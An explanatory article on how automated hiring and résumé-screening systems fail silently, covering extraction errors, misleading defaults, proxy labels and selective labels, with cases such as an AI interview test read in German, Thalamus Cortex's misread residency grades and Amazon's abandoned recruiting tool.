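# How AI hiring systems rank unsuitable candidates highly without any visible error

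## How an automated hiring pipeline works and how it can fail silently

Automated hiring systems read job applications, score each one and pass the highest-scoring to a recruiter. Employers use them because a single vacancy can bring in more applications than anyone has time to read. A large literature covers how these systems can discriminate against groups of applicants, but they can also misjudge who is able to do the job. These errors are hard to spot because the program finishes, the scores fall in their usual range and the recruiter gets a list of names, just as when the ranking is right.

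For *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (MIT Technology Review, 2021), reporters posted a fake vacancy for an office administrator and researcher on two automated interview products, Curious Thing and MyInterview. They set the traits they wanted on each (humility and resilience on Curious Thing, attention to detail on MyInterview), and one of the reporters, Hilke Schellmann, applied. In an ordinary telephone interview with Curious Thing, she scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then retook the interview, answered every question by reading aloud in German from the Wikipedia article on psychometrics, and scored 6 out of 9 for English. She did this again and got another 6.

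She read the same German article to MyInterview, which records video. Like the other product, it returned no error. It gave her a personality profile and a 73% match with the job, enough to put her in the top half of all the people the reporters had asked to apply. The transcript, which began "So humidity is desk a beat-up," showed that the software had mistaken German sounds for English words.

Han Xu, co-founder and chief technology officer of Curious Thing, wrote that nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result "an extremely valuable data point". Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, explained that the algorithm had drawn the personality traits from Schellmann's voice and not from the content of her answers. Fred Oswald, a professor of industrial and organizational psychology at Rice University, objected that intonation is not a reliable guide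 to personality. Donnelly's account is also an odd defence, because if he was right, the product worked as intended and was designed so that a candidate's words did not affect the personality result.

The test was small, and Schellmann told Welcome to the Jungle, in *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI*, that her tests were not "comprehensive or academic". Both companies have also changed since then. *Proactive Phone Voice AI Startup Curious Thing Raises $4.8M* (2022) reports that Curious Thing had moved from recruitment to customer calls by the following year. MyInterview's chief executive, Gillman (2025), announced in *myInterview Joins Radancy* that it had become part of the recruitment-software company Radancy in September 2025. The test is therefore not evidence about any product on sale today, but it is still a clear example of this kind of failure because the right answer was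 obvious.

It is hard to say how many employers use software of this kind. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed members of its research panel in December 2025 and found that 27% of their organizations used AI in recruiting. That figure covers any use in recruiting, and SHRM lists writing job postings and scheduling interviews among the most common uses, along with screening and matching résumés, so the share that uses AI to rank applicants must be 27% or less of the sample. SHRM did not weight the answers to match employers at large, and its report gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. The share of organizations using AI anywhere in HR work was 43% in SHRM's *AI in HR* (2025) and 39% in the newer survey, but the drop may well reflect who answered more than a decline in use.

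CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a different figure from a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, a résumé-building company, in which nearly 80% of hiring managers used AI at some point in recruitment. Both results can be true because SHRM counted organizations rather than managers, but neither measures the share of applications that a machine ranks. SHRM found that 60% of organizations with at least 5,000 employees had AI in their HR functions, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. Since big employers receive more applications, the share of applicants who meet such software is probably higher than the share of employers who run it. SHRM also found that 56% of its respondents did not formally measure whether their AI investments had succeeded, which bears directly on silent errors.

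### From application to short list

Suppose an employer advertises for a payroll accountant and receives 1,000 applications, of which the recruiter will look at ten. Fifty of the applicants are suitable, meaning they could do the job to the employer's stated standard.

These figures are invented, but recruiters do face this kind of pressure. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes a firm whose recruiters reject 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, and cites a finding that recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. At that pace, reading 1,000 applications would take more than eight and a half hours without a break, while reading ten would take about five minutes.

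The hiring pipeline is the series of steps that reduces the 1,000 to ten. Researchers have not agreed on names for its parts. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) divides screening into parsing, representation learning, scoring, short-listing and a final decision, while the survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) covers much more of the hiring process, starting with the job advertisement. A convenient division for tracing a wrong ranking to its source is extraction, scoring, ranking, cut-off and human review.

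**Extraction** turns a document into text, or into named fields such as employer, job title and dates. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025) describes the version that runs inside Alibaba's HR system. The software uses optical character recognition to turn the image of a page into text, then rebuilds the page's layout. It sends the result to a small language model and returns structured fields to the HR system. It handles 240 to 300 résumés a minute, so the 1,000 payroll accountant applications would take about four minutes. Automated interviews also have an extraction step, which turns a recording into a transcript. In the MyInterview test, this step produced the nonsense about humidity.

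**Scoring**, the only stage that does anything resembling judgement, takes the extracted text and the job description and outputs one number per applicant.

**Ranking** sorts applicants by their scores. It adds no information about them, but it changes what the scores mean, because each applicant's place depends on who else applied. *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (2025) includes this comparison with other candidates for the same position in its account of résumé matching.

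**The cut-off** keeps either a fixed number of top-ranked candidates or everyone above a fixed score. In the example, it keeps ten and drops 990.

**Human review** covers the candidates who remain. In the pipeline that *Better Together* (2025) examines, recruiters see a résumé score beside the application materials and choose whom to short-list without a fixed rule or rubric. Even without a hard cut-off, the ranking may influence their choices. For *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023), researchers suspected that the order in which candidates appear affects whom HR officers pick, so they interviewed and shadowed officers who used Taleo, Oracle's recruitment platform.

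Vendors tend to point to this last step when their products are criticized. Bavarian Public Broadcasting found that the scores of another interview product, Retorio, changed with the candidate's video background or glasses. Retorio's managing director, Christoph Hohenberger, told MIT Technology Review that he did not know the details of the journalists' methods, and that the product was "an assisting tool" and "not an automatic filter". The surveys partly support his description of how such tools are used. In the Resume Genius results, only 6% of hiring managers said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. But when a recruiter reads only ten of 1,000 applications, nobody reviews the other 990.

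### What produces the score

Three quite different kinds of software can fill the scoring step, and products often combine them.

A keyword filter gives an application credit for containing words from the job advertisement. The résumé score in *Better Together* works this way. The method is easy to inspect, and its mistakes are easy to predict. If the advertisement asks for "payroll", an applicant who once attended a payroll webinar gets credit, while one who wrote that she "ran monthly salaries for 400 staff" does not. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) identifies the loss of suitable candidates as a drawback of keyword matching.

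Developers train a model on past cases with known outcomes, using a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output resembles those outcomes. The meaning of the model's score therefore depends on which outcome the developers had data on. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) points out that LinkedIn Recruiter, a search tool for recruiters, learns from recruiters' decisions because LinkedIn cannot see how well the chosen candidates later did their jobs.

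Some trained models never predict an outcome at all and measure resemblance instead. They turn the application and the job description into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that stand for the content of a text. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) reports that modern résumé screeners use variants of BERT, an earlier kind of language model, for parsing and matching. A common measure of resemblance is cosine similarity. With **r** for the résumé's vector and **j** for the job's, it is

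similarity(**r**, **j**) = (**r** · **j**) / (‖**r**‖ ‖**j**‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula gives a number for any two non-zero vectors, so a transcript full of nonsense, which has a vector like any other text, still gets a score.

A large language model (LLM), trained on enormous quantities of text, can read an unprocessed application and job description, follow written instructions, and return a score, a choice between candidates or a paragraph of reasons. *AutoScreen-FW* also gives the model sample résumés, a persona to adopt and a list of criteria. An LLM is likely to connect "monthly salaries" with "payroll", which is the main argument for using one. The reasons help a recruiter in a hurry, but they come from the same model as the score, so they aren't an independent check on it.

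### Loud and silent failure

A loud failure shows up as a crash, an error message or missing output, while a silent failure leaves the system running and producing output that is well formed but wrong.

Computer engineers have worried about silent failures for decades, and one of their answers was to make components that can only fail loudly. Schlichting and Schneider's *Fail-Stop Processors* (1983) describes a processor that halts automatically on any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* adds that other fail-stop processors can detect the halt. Another machine can then take over the work, and nobody acts on a wrong result in the meantime. Schlichting and Schneider did not assume that real hardware behaves this way, and aimed for processors that would do so with high probability.

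Parts of a hiring pipeline roughly follow the fail-stop rule. A damaged file can make the extraction software stop with an error, and a scoring service that is switched off returns no scores. But when a model gives 91 out of 100 to someone who cannot do the job, the processor has carried out every instruction correctly, so the rule is not triggered.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) describe a problem closer to the one in hiring in *Gray Failure*, a study of outages at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They found that the worst incidents tended to come from faults that left components partly working. A system is in gray failure when at least one of its users, whether a person or another program, detects a problem that the system's own health check does not. They call this mismatch "differential observability".

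In one of their cases, a driver bug disconnected a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) from the network. The health check relied on a heartbeat, a regular signal that the machine was running, which travelled by a local route that the bug did not affect. The heartbeat kept arriving, so the recovery software did nothing until a customer complained. *Gray Failure*, a conference talk by Li and Huang (2024), presented the same pattern as a continuing problem at Azure.

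The German interview fits the definition well. The product returned scores as usual, and Schellmann could see that they were absurd, but only because she had arranged the test and knew what she had said. A recruiter who received the personality profile and 73% match but did not open the transcript would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Huang and colleagues distinguish four cases, according to whether the user and the health check each detect a problem. If neither does, they count no failure, though they allow that a minor latent fault may be present. A badly wrong ranking can fall into that case. Silent failure is therefore broader than gray failure, and finding it may take someone with ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which candidate is better.

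The people harmed by a ranking error are badly placed to report it. In Azure, the customer with the broken connection knew that it was broken. A suitable applicant whom the software ranked 400th gets a rejection, as do hundreds of people who could not have done the job, so the applicant cannot tell from the rejection that the ranking was wrong.

Huang and colleagues observed that gray failures tend to grow. A program with a memory leak slows down and then crashes, at which point the health check detects the problem that users had already noticed. The hiring case is also worse in this respect, because a wrong score takes no more memory than a right one and a hiring system can produce faulty rankings for years without crashing.

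| | Loud failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Crash, error message or missing output | None; scores and short list look normal |
| Who notices | The people who run the software, or a recruiter with no list | Someone who knows what the right answer should be, or nobody |
| Delay | Usually short | Until someone checks against independent knowledge, which may never happen |
| Harm | A late short list and some repeated work | Interviews for unsuitable people and rejections for suitable ones, for every vacancy the fault affects |

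### Why a ranking is prone to silent failure

In many programs, a simple rule can catch some mistakes because certain outputs cannot be correct, such as a negative salary or unbalanced accounts in payroll software. No such rule exists for a ranking, because any order of 1,000 applicants is possible and the list alone does not show whether the order is wrong.

Sorting also produces a top ten even if none of the 1,000 applicants could do the job. The pipeline would still deliver ten names if the scores were random. In that case, even with 50 suitable people among the 1,000, about six in ten lists would contain none of them. All these lists look alike to the recruiter, since each shows ten names in descending order of score.

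A fixed minimum score, such as 80 out of 100, can reveal that a pool has no suitable applicants by producing an empty list, but only if 80 means the same thing from one vacancy to the next and unsuitable applicants rarely reach it. The employer cannot learn either of those things from the scores. Even when the list is empty, a recruiter with a post to fill may well lower the minimum.

If 50 applicants are suitable and the short list has ten places, every unsuitable person on the list takes a place that a suitable applicant could have had. The employer may discover that the person is unsuitable when the interview goes badly, but will not notice that a suitable applicant was left out, because nobody at the company meets the applicant who ranked eleventh.

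The payroll vacancy shows how little separates the two kinds of failure. Before scoring begins, the pipeline has to fetch the job description from the employer's HR system. Suppose the connection drops one night. In one version of the software, the scoring step finds no job description and stops. The next morning, the recruiter sees an error message instead of a short list, a technician restores the connection, and the ranking is ready by lunchtime, half a day late.

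In another version, a developer has added a safeguard that uses the last saved copy if the fetch fails. That copy is two years old, from when the post was for a general accountant, and doesn't mention payroll. All 1,000 applications receive a score, and the log shows 1,000 successful requests. The top ten candidates are experienced accountants with good scores, but seven have never run a payroll. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in Azure, where recovery mechanisms designed for components that were either working or stopped could sometimes make a gray failure worse.

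The recruiter skims the shortlist and sees ten accountants who seem solid. The employer interviews them all, finds the seven unsuitable ones a little disappointing, and hires one of the other three. The new hire does the job well, so nobody has any reason to check the software. Seven suitable applicants who should have been shortlisted are rejected with the same email as the other unsuccessful applicants.

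## Errors made when applications are turned into data

The two-year-old job description spoiled the ranking for all 1,000 applicants, but an extraction error can affect a single application, which makes it harder to notice. Extraction also happens before scoring, so even a perfect scoring model would score something the applicant never wrote.

### From a page to a record

A PDF is much like a set of drawing instructions that place each character at a certain point on the page. Many PDFs don't record which words belong to the same column, so extraction software has to infer this from the positions. A scanned page is only an image, so optical character recognition (OCR) has to work out each letter from its shape. A further step sorts the text into fields. Web forms avoid much of this because applicants type into the fields themselves, although some forms fill in the fields from an uploaded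 résumé and leave the applicant to correct the result.

Software often misreads résumés that are laid out in columns. For example, the left column might list the job "Shop assistant" with "2012–2023" on the line below, while the right column, at the same height, lists "Payroll certificate" with "2023" below it. Software that reads straight across the page gets "Shop assistant Payroll certificate" followed by "2012–2023 2023". The next step has to match the dates to an entry, and it may credit the applicant with eleven years in payroll. A person would see the gap between the columns and is unlikely to make this mistake. Layout can also change an LLM's score directly, but that effect belongs with the evidence on how language models judge résumés.

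Software can misinterpret dates even when it reads every character correctly. If a British applicant lists a payroll job from 01/02/2023 to 01/12/2023, they worked there for ten months, from February to December. Software that expects American dates records ten days in January. Another applicant covered for a payroll clerk for three months in 2015 and gave no end date. If the software takes a missing end date to mean that the job continues, it records eleven years instead of three months.

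Length limits can remove part of a résumé. The original version of BERT, the model behind many résumé screeners, accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is usually fewer than 400 words of English. A program built on such a model may cut a longer résumé at the limit and score the first part as if it were the whole. An applicant who opens with a confident summary and leaves the details for page two then scores higher than one who opens with her education and describes her payroll work on page two. Recent LLMs accept far longer texts, but a database field or web form earlier in the pipeline may have its own limit.

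A program can also attach one applicant's data to another applicant. Suppose it sends applications to the extraction service in batches of 100 and matches the results to the applicants by their order. If the 41st file fails and the service returns only 99 results, the 41st applicant gets the 42nd applicant's data, the 42nd gets the 43rd's, and so on. The last applicant gets nothing, unless the program fills the gap.

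LLMs can make their own kind of error by adding information that the document does not contain. Developers often give the model a template to complete, with fields such as "years of payroll experience" that must hold a whole number. If the résumé gives no number and the template has no option for "unknown", the model still has to return one. For a senior accountant it may return 5, a plausible figure that has no basis in the résumé.

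### Why a format check passes all of these

Most pipelines check the extracted record before scoring it. The check typically confirms that every required field is present and holds the right type of value. For example, years of experience might have to be a whole number between 0 and 50.

The check compares each record with a template and never with the original document, so it can only find errors that make a record look unlike other records. It accepts a job that lasted ten days as readily as eleven years in payroll. It accepts a résumé cut off at the length limit, because the first 400 words still contain a name, an employer and some dates. It also accepts the 42nd applicant's career history attached to the wrong person, because the history itself is a valid record. The 5 that the model invented is the least likely error to be caught, because the developers designed the template to make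 the model return a number in exactly that form.

Stricter checks help with some of these faults. An identifier that stays with each application prevents the mix-up in the batch. Developers can also make the LLM quote the passage that supports each value and then search the document for the quotation, which would expose the invented 5. This check would not catch the error in the shop assistant's data, because "Payroll certificate" and "2012–2023" both appear on the page.

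### How a default hides a failure

Sometimes a step does produce an error, but the surrounding software hides it. Developers write error handling so that one bad file does not hold up 999 others. If the scoring service doesn't respond, the program may try again, and if the second attempt fails, it still has to put something in the score column.

Filling a missing score with the average can misplace an applicant in the ranking, even though it seems fair because it neither rewards nor punishes her for a technical fault. The average of the whole group stays the same, but the applicant's rank depends on the score she is given. In the payroll vacancy, an applicant with an average score would rank somewhere around 500th. An unsuitable applicant might gain a few hundred places and still not get an interview, but a suitable one is out of the running even though the software never scored her application.

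Default values can put unsuitable people on the short list when the overall score combines several parts. Suppose the software scores each applicant out of 100 on accounting, payroll and software skills, and averages the three scores. The applicant in tenth place, the last on the short list, has run a payroll for six years and scores 80, 95 and 78, for an average of 84.3.

A financial accountant further down the list scores 96 for accounting and 90 for software skills. He has never worked in payroll and should score about 12 for it. His résumé doesn't mention payroll, so the extraction step returns an empty field, which the scoring step treats as a reading error. His total then depends on how the developers chose to handle reading errors.

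| Treatment of the payroll part | His total | Above 84.3? |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 points he deserves | 66 | No |
| Zero | 62 | No |
| 60, the average of applicants whose payroll experience the software found | 82 | No |
| Leave the part out and average the other two | 93 | Yes |

Leaving out the missing part in effect assumes that he is as good at payroll as he is at everything else, although it seems the most cautious of these options because it invents nothing. He goes near the top of the list, and the woman who has run a payroll for six years drops to eleventh. Using the average of 60 would also have put him on the short list if the other applicants had been slightly weaker.

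Filling an empty payroll field with a generous default value favors the applicants the employer wants to screen out, because those who have never run a payroll are the most likely to have an empty one.

The system could instead mark the application "not scored" and send it to a person. If 30 of the 1,000 applications failed this way, a recruiter spending the median 31 seconds on each would need about 15 minutes to review them.

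### The Thalamus Cortex case

In autumn 2025, people selecting medical graduates for US residencies, the hospital posts in which doctors train in a specialty, saw wrong data of this kind. Residency programs look at grades from clerkships, which are periods of supervised clinical work during medical school, but these grades are hard to compare. Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) reports that medical schools use more than 40 grading scales, and that among schools that award honors, the share of students who receive them in a clerkship ranges from 5% to 99.9%.

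Thalamus sells software for residency recruitment. Its review platform, Cortex, extracts grades from each transcript and displays them in a standard form. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the national application service, began offering Cortex free to residency programs after what Thalamus described as a pilot in three specialties, so many programs were using it for the first time when the season opened on September 24, 2025. By October 6, Thalamus was publicly answering complaints about wrong grades.

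Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025) explains how Cortex read the transcripts. The software parsed a PDF's text directly, or used an LLM to transcribe it if the PDF was an image. Another LLM step then picked out the course names and grades and assigned them to seven core clerkships, such as surgery and pediatrics. When a school gave a single grade for a cluster of clerkships, the tool copied that grade into the field for each one.

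Cortex had a sensible safeguard against the default problem. When it could not read a grade with enough confidence, or when a transcript produced fewer characters than a set minimum, it showed a "View Transcript" link in place of the grade, so the reviewer could see that something was missing and open the original. But the character minimum only catches pages that come out nearly blank, not a single missing letter. On a common scale, H stands for honors, HP for high pass and P for pass, so software that drops one letter of "HP" produces another valid grade, either better or worse than the real one.

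Cortex also displays a percentile beside each grade, set at the midpoint of that grade's band, so an extraction error for one student can change other students' percentiles. If eight students in a group of ten pass and two fail, those who passed get a percentile of 60 and those who failed get 10. Suppose the software misreads one pass as a fail. That student falls from 60 to 15, the other seven who passed rise to 65, and the two who failed rise to 15. All ten percentiles change, although the software read nine of the transcripts correctly.

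Even a correctly calculated percentile could mislead. The methodology defines it as the percentage of students with the same grade or a lower one, so a pass in this example would be 100. Thalamus acknowledged that some programs expected the percentiles to match the medical school's own performance evaluation, which they were not designed to do. A percentile of 60 looks normal under any of these interpretations.

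### What the company's figures mean

On October 16, Thalamus announced that it had received 10 reported inaccuracies out of more than 4,000 customer inquiries that season. The implied rate of a quarter of one percent is a poor measure of how many grades were wrong, because the 4,000 were inquiries to the company, not grades that someone had checked, and the ten were only the cases that a user had noticed and reported. Users can miss silent errors, so the number of reports can be small however many grades are wrong.

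In the same announcement, Thalamus said that Cortex was "now" more than 99.3% accurate. To reach that accuracy, it ran the affected transcripts through three OpenAI models and compared the results. It also built a second extraction process for the schools' performance evaluations, tested both processes against about 20,000 grades, and displayed the more accurate output. The figure therefore describes the repaired tool. Thalamus did not publish the accuracy at the start of the season, when reviewers first saw the grades, though it said that this season's accuracy was consistent with earlier years. Agreement among three models from one company is also limited evidence of accuracy, because all three could misread the same smudged letter in the same way.

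It matters which kind of accuracy this is. Thalamus tracks precision, which is how often a displayed grade is right, and recall, which is how many of the grades on the transcripts the tool captures. It also tracks the F1 score, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The announcement doesn't specify which measure the 99.3% refers to. Poor recall means the reviewer has to open the transcript to find a missing grade, while poor precision means the reviewer sees a wrong grade. A tool with 99.9% recall and only 98.7% precision would have an F1 score of 99.3%.

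Suppose that the figure does mean that each displayed grade is right 99.3% of the time. An applicant may have seven grades, and if errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.048

or about 4.8%, roughly one applicant in 21. An error rate that sounds negligible for a single grade is less comfortable for a whole application.

Errors probably aren't independent, since one bad scan can cause several wrong grades. Among 1,000 applicants with seven grades each, an error rate of 0.7% means 49 wrong grades. Those could belong to as many as 49 people or, if every bad scan made all seven grades wrong, to only seven. The errors may be concentrated among international graduates, whose transcripts, according to the methodology, are more likely to be blurred, handwritten, or scanned diagonally or upside down. Accuracy for these graduates could therefore be much lower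 than the overall 99.3%.

Thalamus attributed the errors to "OCR reading variances" caused by poor or misaligned documents, and denied that "AI hallucination" was responsible. The distinction is unclear because Thalamus describes the OCR for image-based transcripts in its methodology as powered by an LLM, and warns that such models may "fabricate structure from ambiguous transcript data". A crooked scan may well have been the original cause, but the software could still have inserted a letter that wasn't on the page rather than misread one.

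### Later reports and the question of ranking

Criticism of Cortex continued after the October repair, and WIRED later published a report on it. Mondaq's *The Algorithm Ate My Residency (And Other Stories For Employers)*, a legal commentary, says that a study in *The Laryngoscope*, a journal for ear, nose and throat specialists, supported WIRED's report, and that physicians at a national meeting saw applicants' grades change on the screen. Thalamus' chief executive told WIRED that this was a display problem and that the screen got stuck when a user clicked too fast. That would be a different fault from a misread transcript, and both explanations could be true. But a screen that sticks while the reviewer moves to the next applicant could show one person's grades beside another person's name, as in the mix-up in the batch of 100.

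None of this shows that Cortex ranked anyone wrongly. Thalamus says it did not use AI to score or rank applicants. Its *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025) states that programs could not filter or sort applicants by the extracted grades, and that no scoring or selection algorithm used them. *AI Transforms Otolaryngology* (Ahmed, Krane and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that Cortex does not generate rank lists. Each program builds its own scorecard, reviewers enter their scores, and the system combines them. The case is therefore evidence of wrong inputs, and a wrong grade could affect an applicant's place only if a reviewer believed it.

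Thalamus considered that unlikely, because in every reported case the reviewers had found the right grade in the original documents. It also said there was no evidence of any effect on interviews, and that only about 10% of programs had evaluated and selected applicants with Cortex so far. But a reviewer who trusted a wrong grade would have had no reason to report it, so the reported cases cannot show how often that happened. The advice to check the originals also seems to conflict with the tool's purpose. Thalamus listed "Analysis of grades without manual review of a transcript" as a key feature in the 2024 version of its methodology. It dropped that item in the 2025 version and told programs to confirm critical details against the transcript when in doubt.

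Mondaq claims that Cortex rejected an applicant, Chad Markey, because he had described a medical leave of absence as taken for "personal reasons". Markey had received rejections while similar classmates got interviews. He created 6,000 synthetic applicants and reconstructed the software from the patents of its maker, Thalamus. The reconstruction strongly favored a medical description of the leave over "personal reasons". This shows how a system based on the patents might behave, but it cannot establish what Cortex did with his application, because companies patent many things they never put into a product. Thalamus denies that its AI scored or ranked applicants in his cycle.

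Applicants were best placed to spot a wrong grade because they knew what they had earned, but they could not see what Cortex displayed. Thalamus did not email all applicants about the errors, saying it wanted to avoid "unnecessary panic or confusion", and it advised them against contacting programs about their transcripts. It later apologized to those who would have liked wider communication. It also promised a portal, planned for the season beginning in July 2026, where applicants and medical schools could see the extracted grades and confirm or correct them. For schools that agreed to take part, it proposed to receive grades directly as data, so they would not have to be read from a page.

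## Models trained to predict the wrong thing

The score can be wrong even if every record matches its résumé. Developers have to train the model on examples of good and bad applicants, but an employer's records rarely show who could have done the job.

### How a model learns from past applicants

Training starts with a table of past applications, one row per applicant. Most columns hold features, which are facts from the application, such as years of experience, the last employer, or whether the applicant has run a payroll. One column holds the label, the outcome the model should predict. It might record whether recruiters interviewed the applicant, whether the company hired her, or how her manager rated her after a year. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the employer really wants to know.

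A common type of model, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 100:

score = 100 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

The x's are the features and the b's are the weights. Training fits the weights to the labels, so the score estimates the percent chance that a new applicant would get the label "yes".

Nothing in this procedure refers to the job itself. Suppose the employer with the payroll vacancy trains a model on earlier applications for the same post and uses "interviewed" as the label. Its recruiters favored people from large accounting firms and ignored payroll experience. The figures for 1,000 of the records are below, although nobody at the company knows those in the last column.

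| Last employer | Applicants | Interviewed | Suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firm | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Any other employer | 900 | 10 | 45 |

A model that fits these records gives a score of 40 to everyone from a large firm and about 1 to everyone else. Payroll experience gets a weight near zero, because recruiters interviewed people with and without it at the same rate. The model predicts the recruiters' decisions accurately, but 5% of the applicants in each row are suitable, so an applicant's last employer doesn't help predict whether they can do the job. A short list of ten people from large firms would contain an average of 0.5 suitable people, the same as ten applicants chosen at random.

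*Hiring as Exploration* studies 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The researchers trained one model to imitate the recruiters' choice of whom to interview. Given one applicant whom the recruiters had interviewed and one whom they had not, the model ranked the interviewed one higher 77% of the time. Among the interviewed applicants, though, its score had almost no relation to whether the company hired them, and those with higher scores were hired slightly less often.

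The researchers built this model for comparison, but they describe its label as a common choice. The label is convenient for vendors because every past applicant has a recorded interview decision, while few have a performance record. Performance labels can also be flawed, because managers' ratings can reflect their personal tastes and simple counts can reward the wrong behavior. If an employer rates payroll staff by how many payslips they process, a model trained on those ratings will rank fast workers highly, including those who miss errors.

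### Why a held-out test reports success

Developers usually keep some records out of training and test the finished model on them. This helps detect whether the model has memorized its examples, but the held-out records have the same kind of label as the training records.

Suppose that the 1,000 applications in the table were the held-out ones. The developers pair each of the 50 interviewed applicants with each of the 950 others, which makes 47,500 pairs, and count how often the model gives the interviewed person the higher score. It does so in 35,600 pairs. In another 11,300 the scores are equal, and by convention each of those counts as half. The result is

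(35,600 + 5,650) / 47,500 ≈ 0.87

so the developers report that the model ranks 87% of pairs correctly. If they could run the same test with suitable and unsuitable applicants, the result would be exactly 50%, which is what tossing a coin would achieve. The company can calculate the 87% from its records but not the 50%. Testing on ten times as many records would make the 87% more precise without making it any more relevant.

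Cowgill (2020) reaches the same conclusion mathematically in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*. If recruiters are biased and completely consistent, a model trained on their decisions reproduces the bias exactly and fits the historical records very well. Cross-validation, in which developers repeat the held-out test on different slices of the data, does not reveal the problem.

A good test result can lead developers to choose the worse model. *Hiring as Exploration* describes a second model, trained only on applicants who had been interviewed, that predicted which of them the company would hire. It ranked 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 77% for the model that imitated the recruiters. But those figures measure different predictions about different groups of people, and the second model was more useful. Among interviewed applicants, the company had hired 17% to 20% of those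 favored only by the second model, compared with 5% to 8% of those favored only by the model that imitated the recruiters.

### Applicants whose performance nobody knows

Job performance would be a better label, but a company only observes it for the people it hires, who made up 0.6% of applicants in the data for *Hiring as Exploration*. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have labels. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, uses the example of bail, where a court can only find out whether a defendant would fail to return if the judge releases him.

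*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states the problem in terms of probabilities. Let X stand for an applicant's features, Y = 1 for good performance and D = 1 for a decision to hire. The employer wants

P(Y = 1 | X)

the chance that an applicant with these features would do well. Training on past employees estimates

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)

the chance that such an applicant would do well, given that recruiters had already chosen to hire her.

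A model trained only on the people an employer hired can put unsuitable applicants at the top of its ranking. Suppose the employer has hired 60 accountants, all of them qualified, of whom 45 did well and 15 did badly. The qualification is essential to the job, but it cannot help the model separate the 45 from the 15 because all 60 have it, so the model has no reason to give it any weight. If an applicant without the qualification resembles the 45 in other ways, he gets a high score. The training data contains no evidence that the qualification matters because recruiters turned away the applicants who lacked it.

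The gap in the records also harms suitable applicants. If the company has never hired anyone from a small business, the model has to estimate their performance using the records of people from other backgrounds. If the estimate is too low, the company keeps rejecting these applicants after it starts using the model, and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate.

Some developers fill the gap by counting everyone who didn't get an interview as a failure. *Hiring as Exploration* avoids this method because it treats a recruiter's decision to reject someone as proof that the decision was right. In the payroll table, where the recruiters' choices were unrelated to suitability, the method would label 47 or 48 of the 50 suitable applicants as failures.

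Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a model is better than the recruiters it might replace. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the new one is supposed to improve. When a model picks someone whom recruiters rejected, nobody knows how well that person would have done the job.

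*Hiring as Exploration* estimated the missing outcomes from those of interviewed applicants with similar features. By that estimate, the company would hire 32% of the people chosen for interview by a model trained on hiring outcomes. It actually hired 10% of the people its recruiters chose. The estimate would be too high if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that were not in the data. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the paper could check this by comparing strict recruiters, who let fewer people through, with lenient ones. The strict recruiters did not pick better candidates, so recruiters probably weren't seeing much that the model missed.

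To reduce this problem, the researchers also tested a second version of the model that added a bonus to the score of any applicant who differed from those in the training data. The company would then interview some unfamiliar kinds of people and learn how they did. This version's estimated hiring rate was 27%, a little below the first version's 32% but far above the recruiters' 10%. The researchers counted a candidate as good if the company made an offer and the candidate accepted, so the results show that a model can predict the company's later judgment, which is only a proxy for good work. For a small group of employees with performance ratings, they found some suggestive evidence that higher scores also went with better ratings.

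### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The best-known failure of a model trained on past applicants is Amazon's, which a Reuters investigation made public in October 2018. A team at Amazon had been building software since 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. It trained the software on résumés that people had sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. The Star's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* attributes the Reuters account to five people familiar with the project, and RNZ's *Amazon scraps sexist AI recruiting tool* (2018) has a fuller version of the text.

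The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each to recognize about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models gave little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as the ability to write various kinds of code. They favored verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, including "executed" and "captured". They also scored down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's".

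The case became famous as an example of sex discrimination, but the sources also told Reuters that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returned results almost at random. They blamed problems with the underlying data without giving details, and the published accounts do not say what label the models used.

The model gave coding skills little weight, perhaps because nearly everyone who applied for a programming job could program. Those skills would then not have separated the successful applicants from the rest, just as the qualification could not separate the 60 accountants. The low weight does little harm while every new applicant can program too. But the team wanted software to search the web for people worth recruiting, and many people on the web who "executed" projects have never written any code.

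The size of the models may explain the randomness. A model for one job in one place probably learned from far fewer than 50,000 past applicants, so it had more terms than examples. Some words will then match the successful applicants by chance, and the model can give those words large weights that do not help it assess new applicants. Because chance patterns do not repeat in new records, a held-out test would normally expose this fault, unlike the one in the payroll example.

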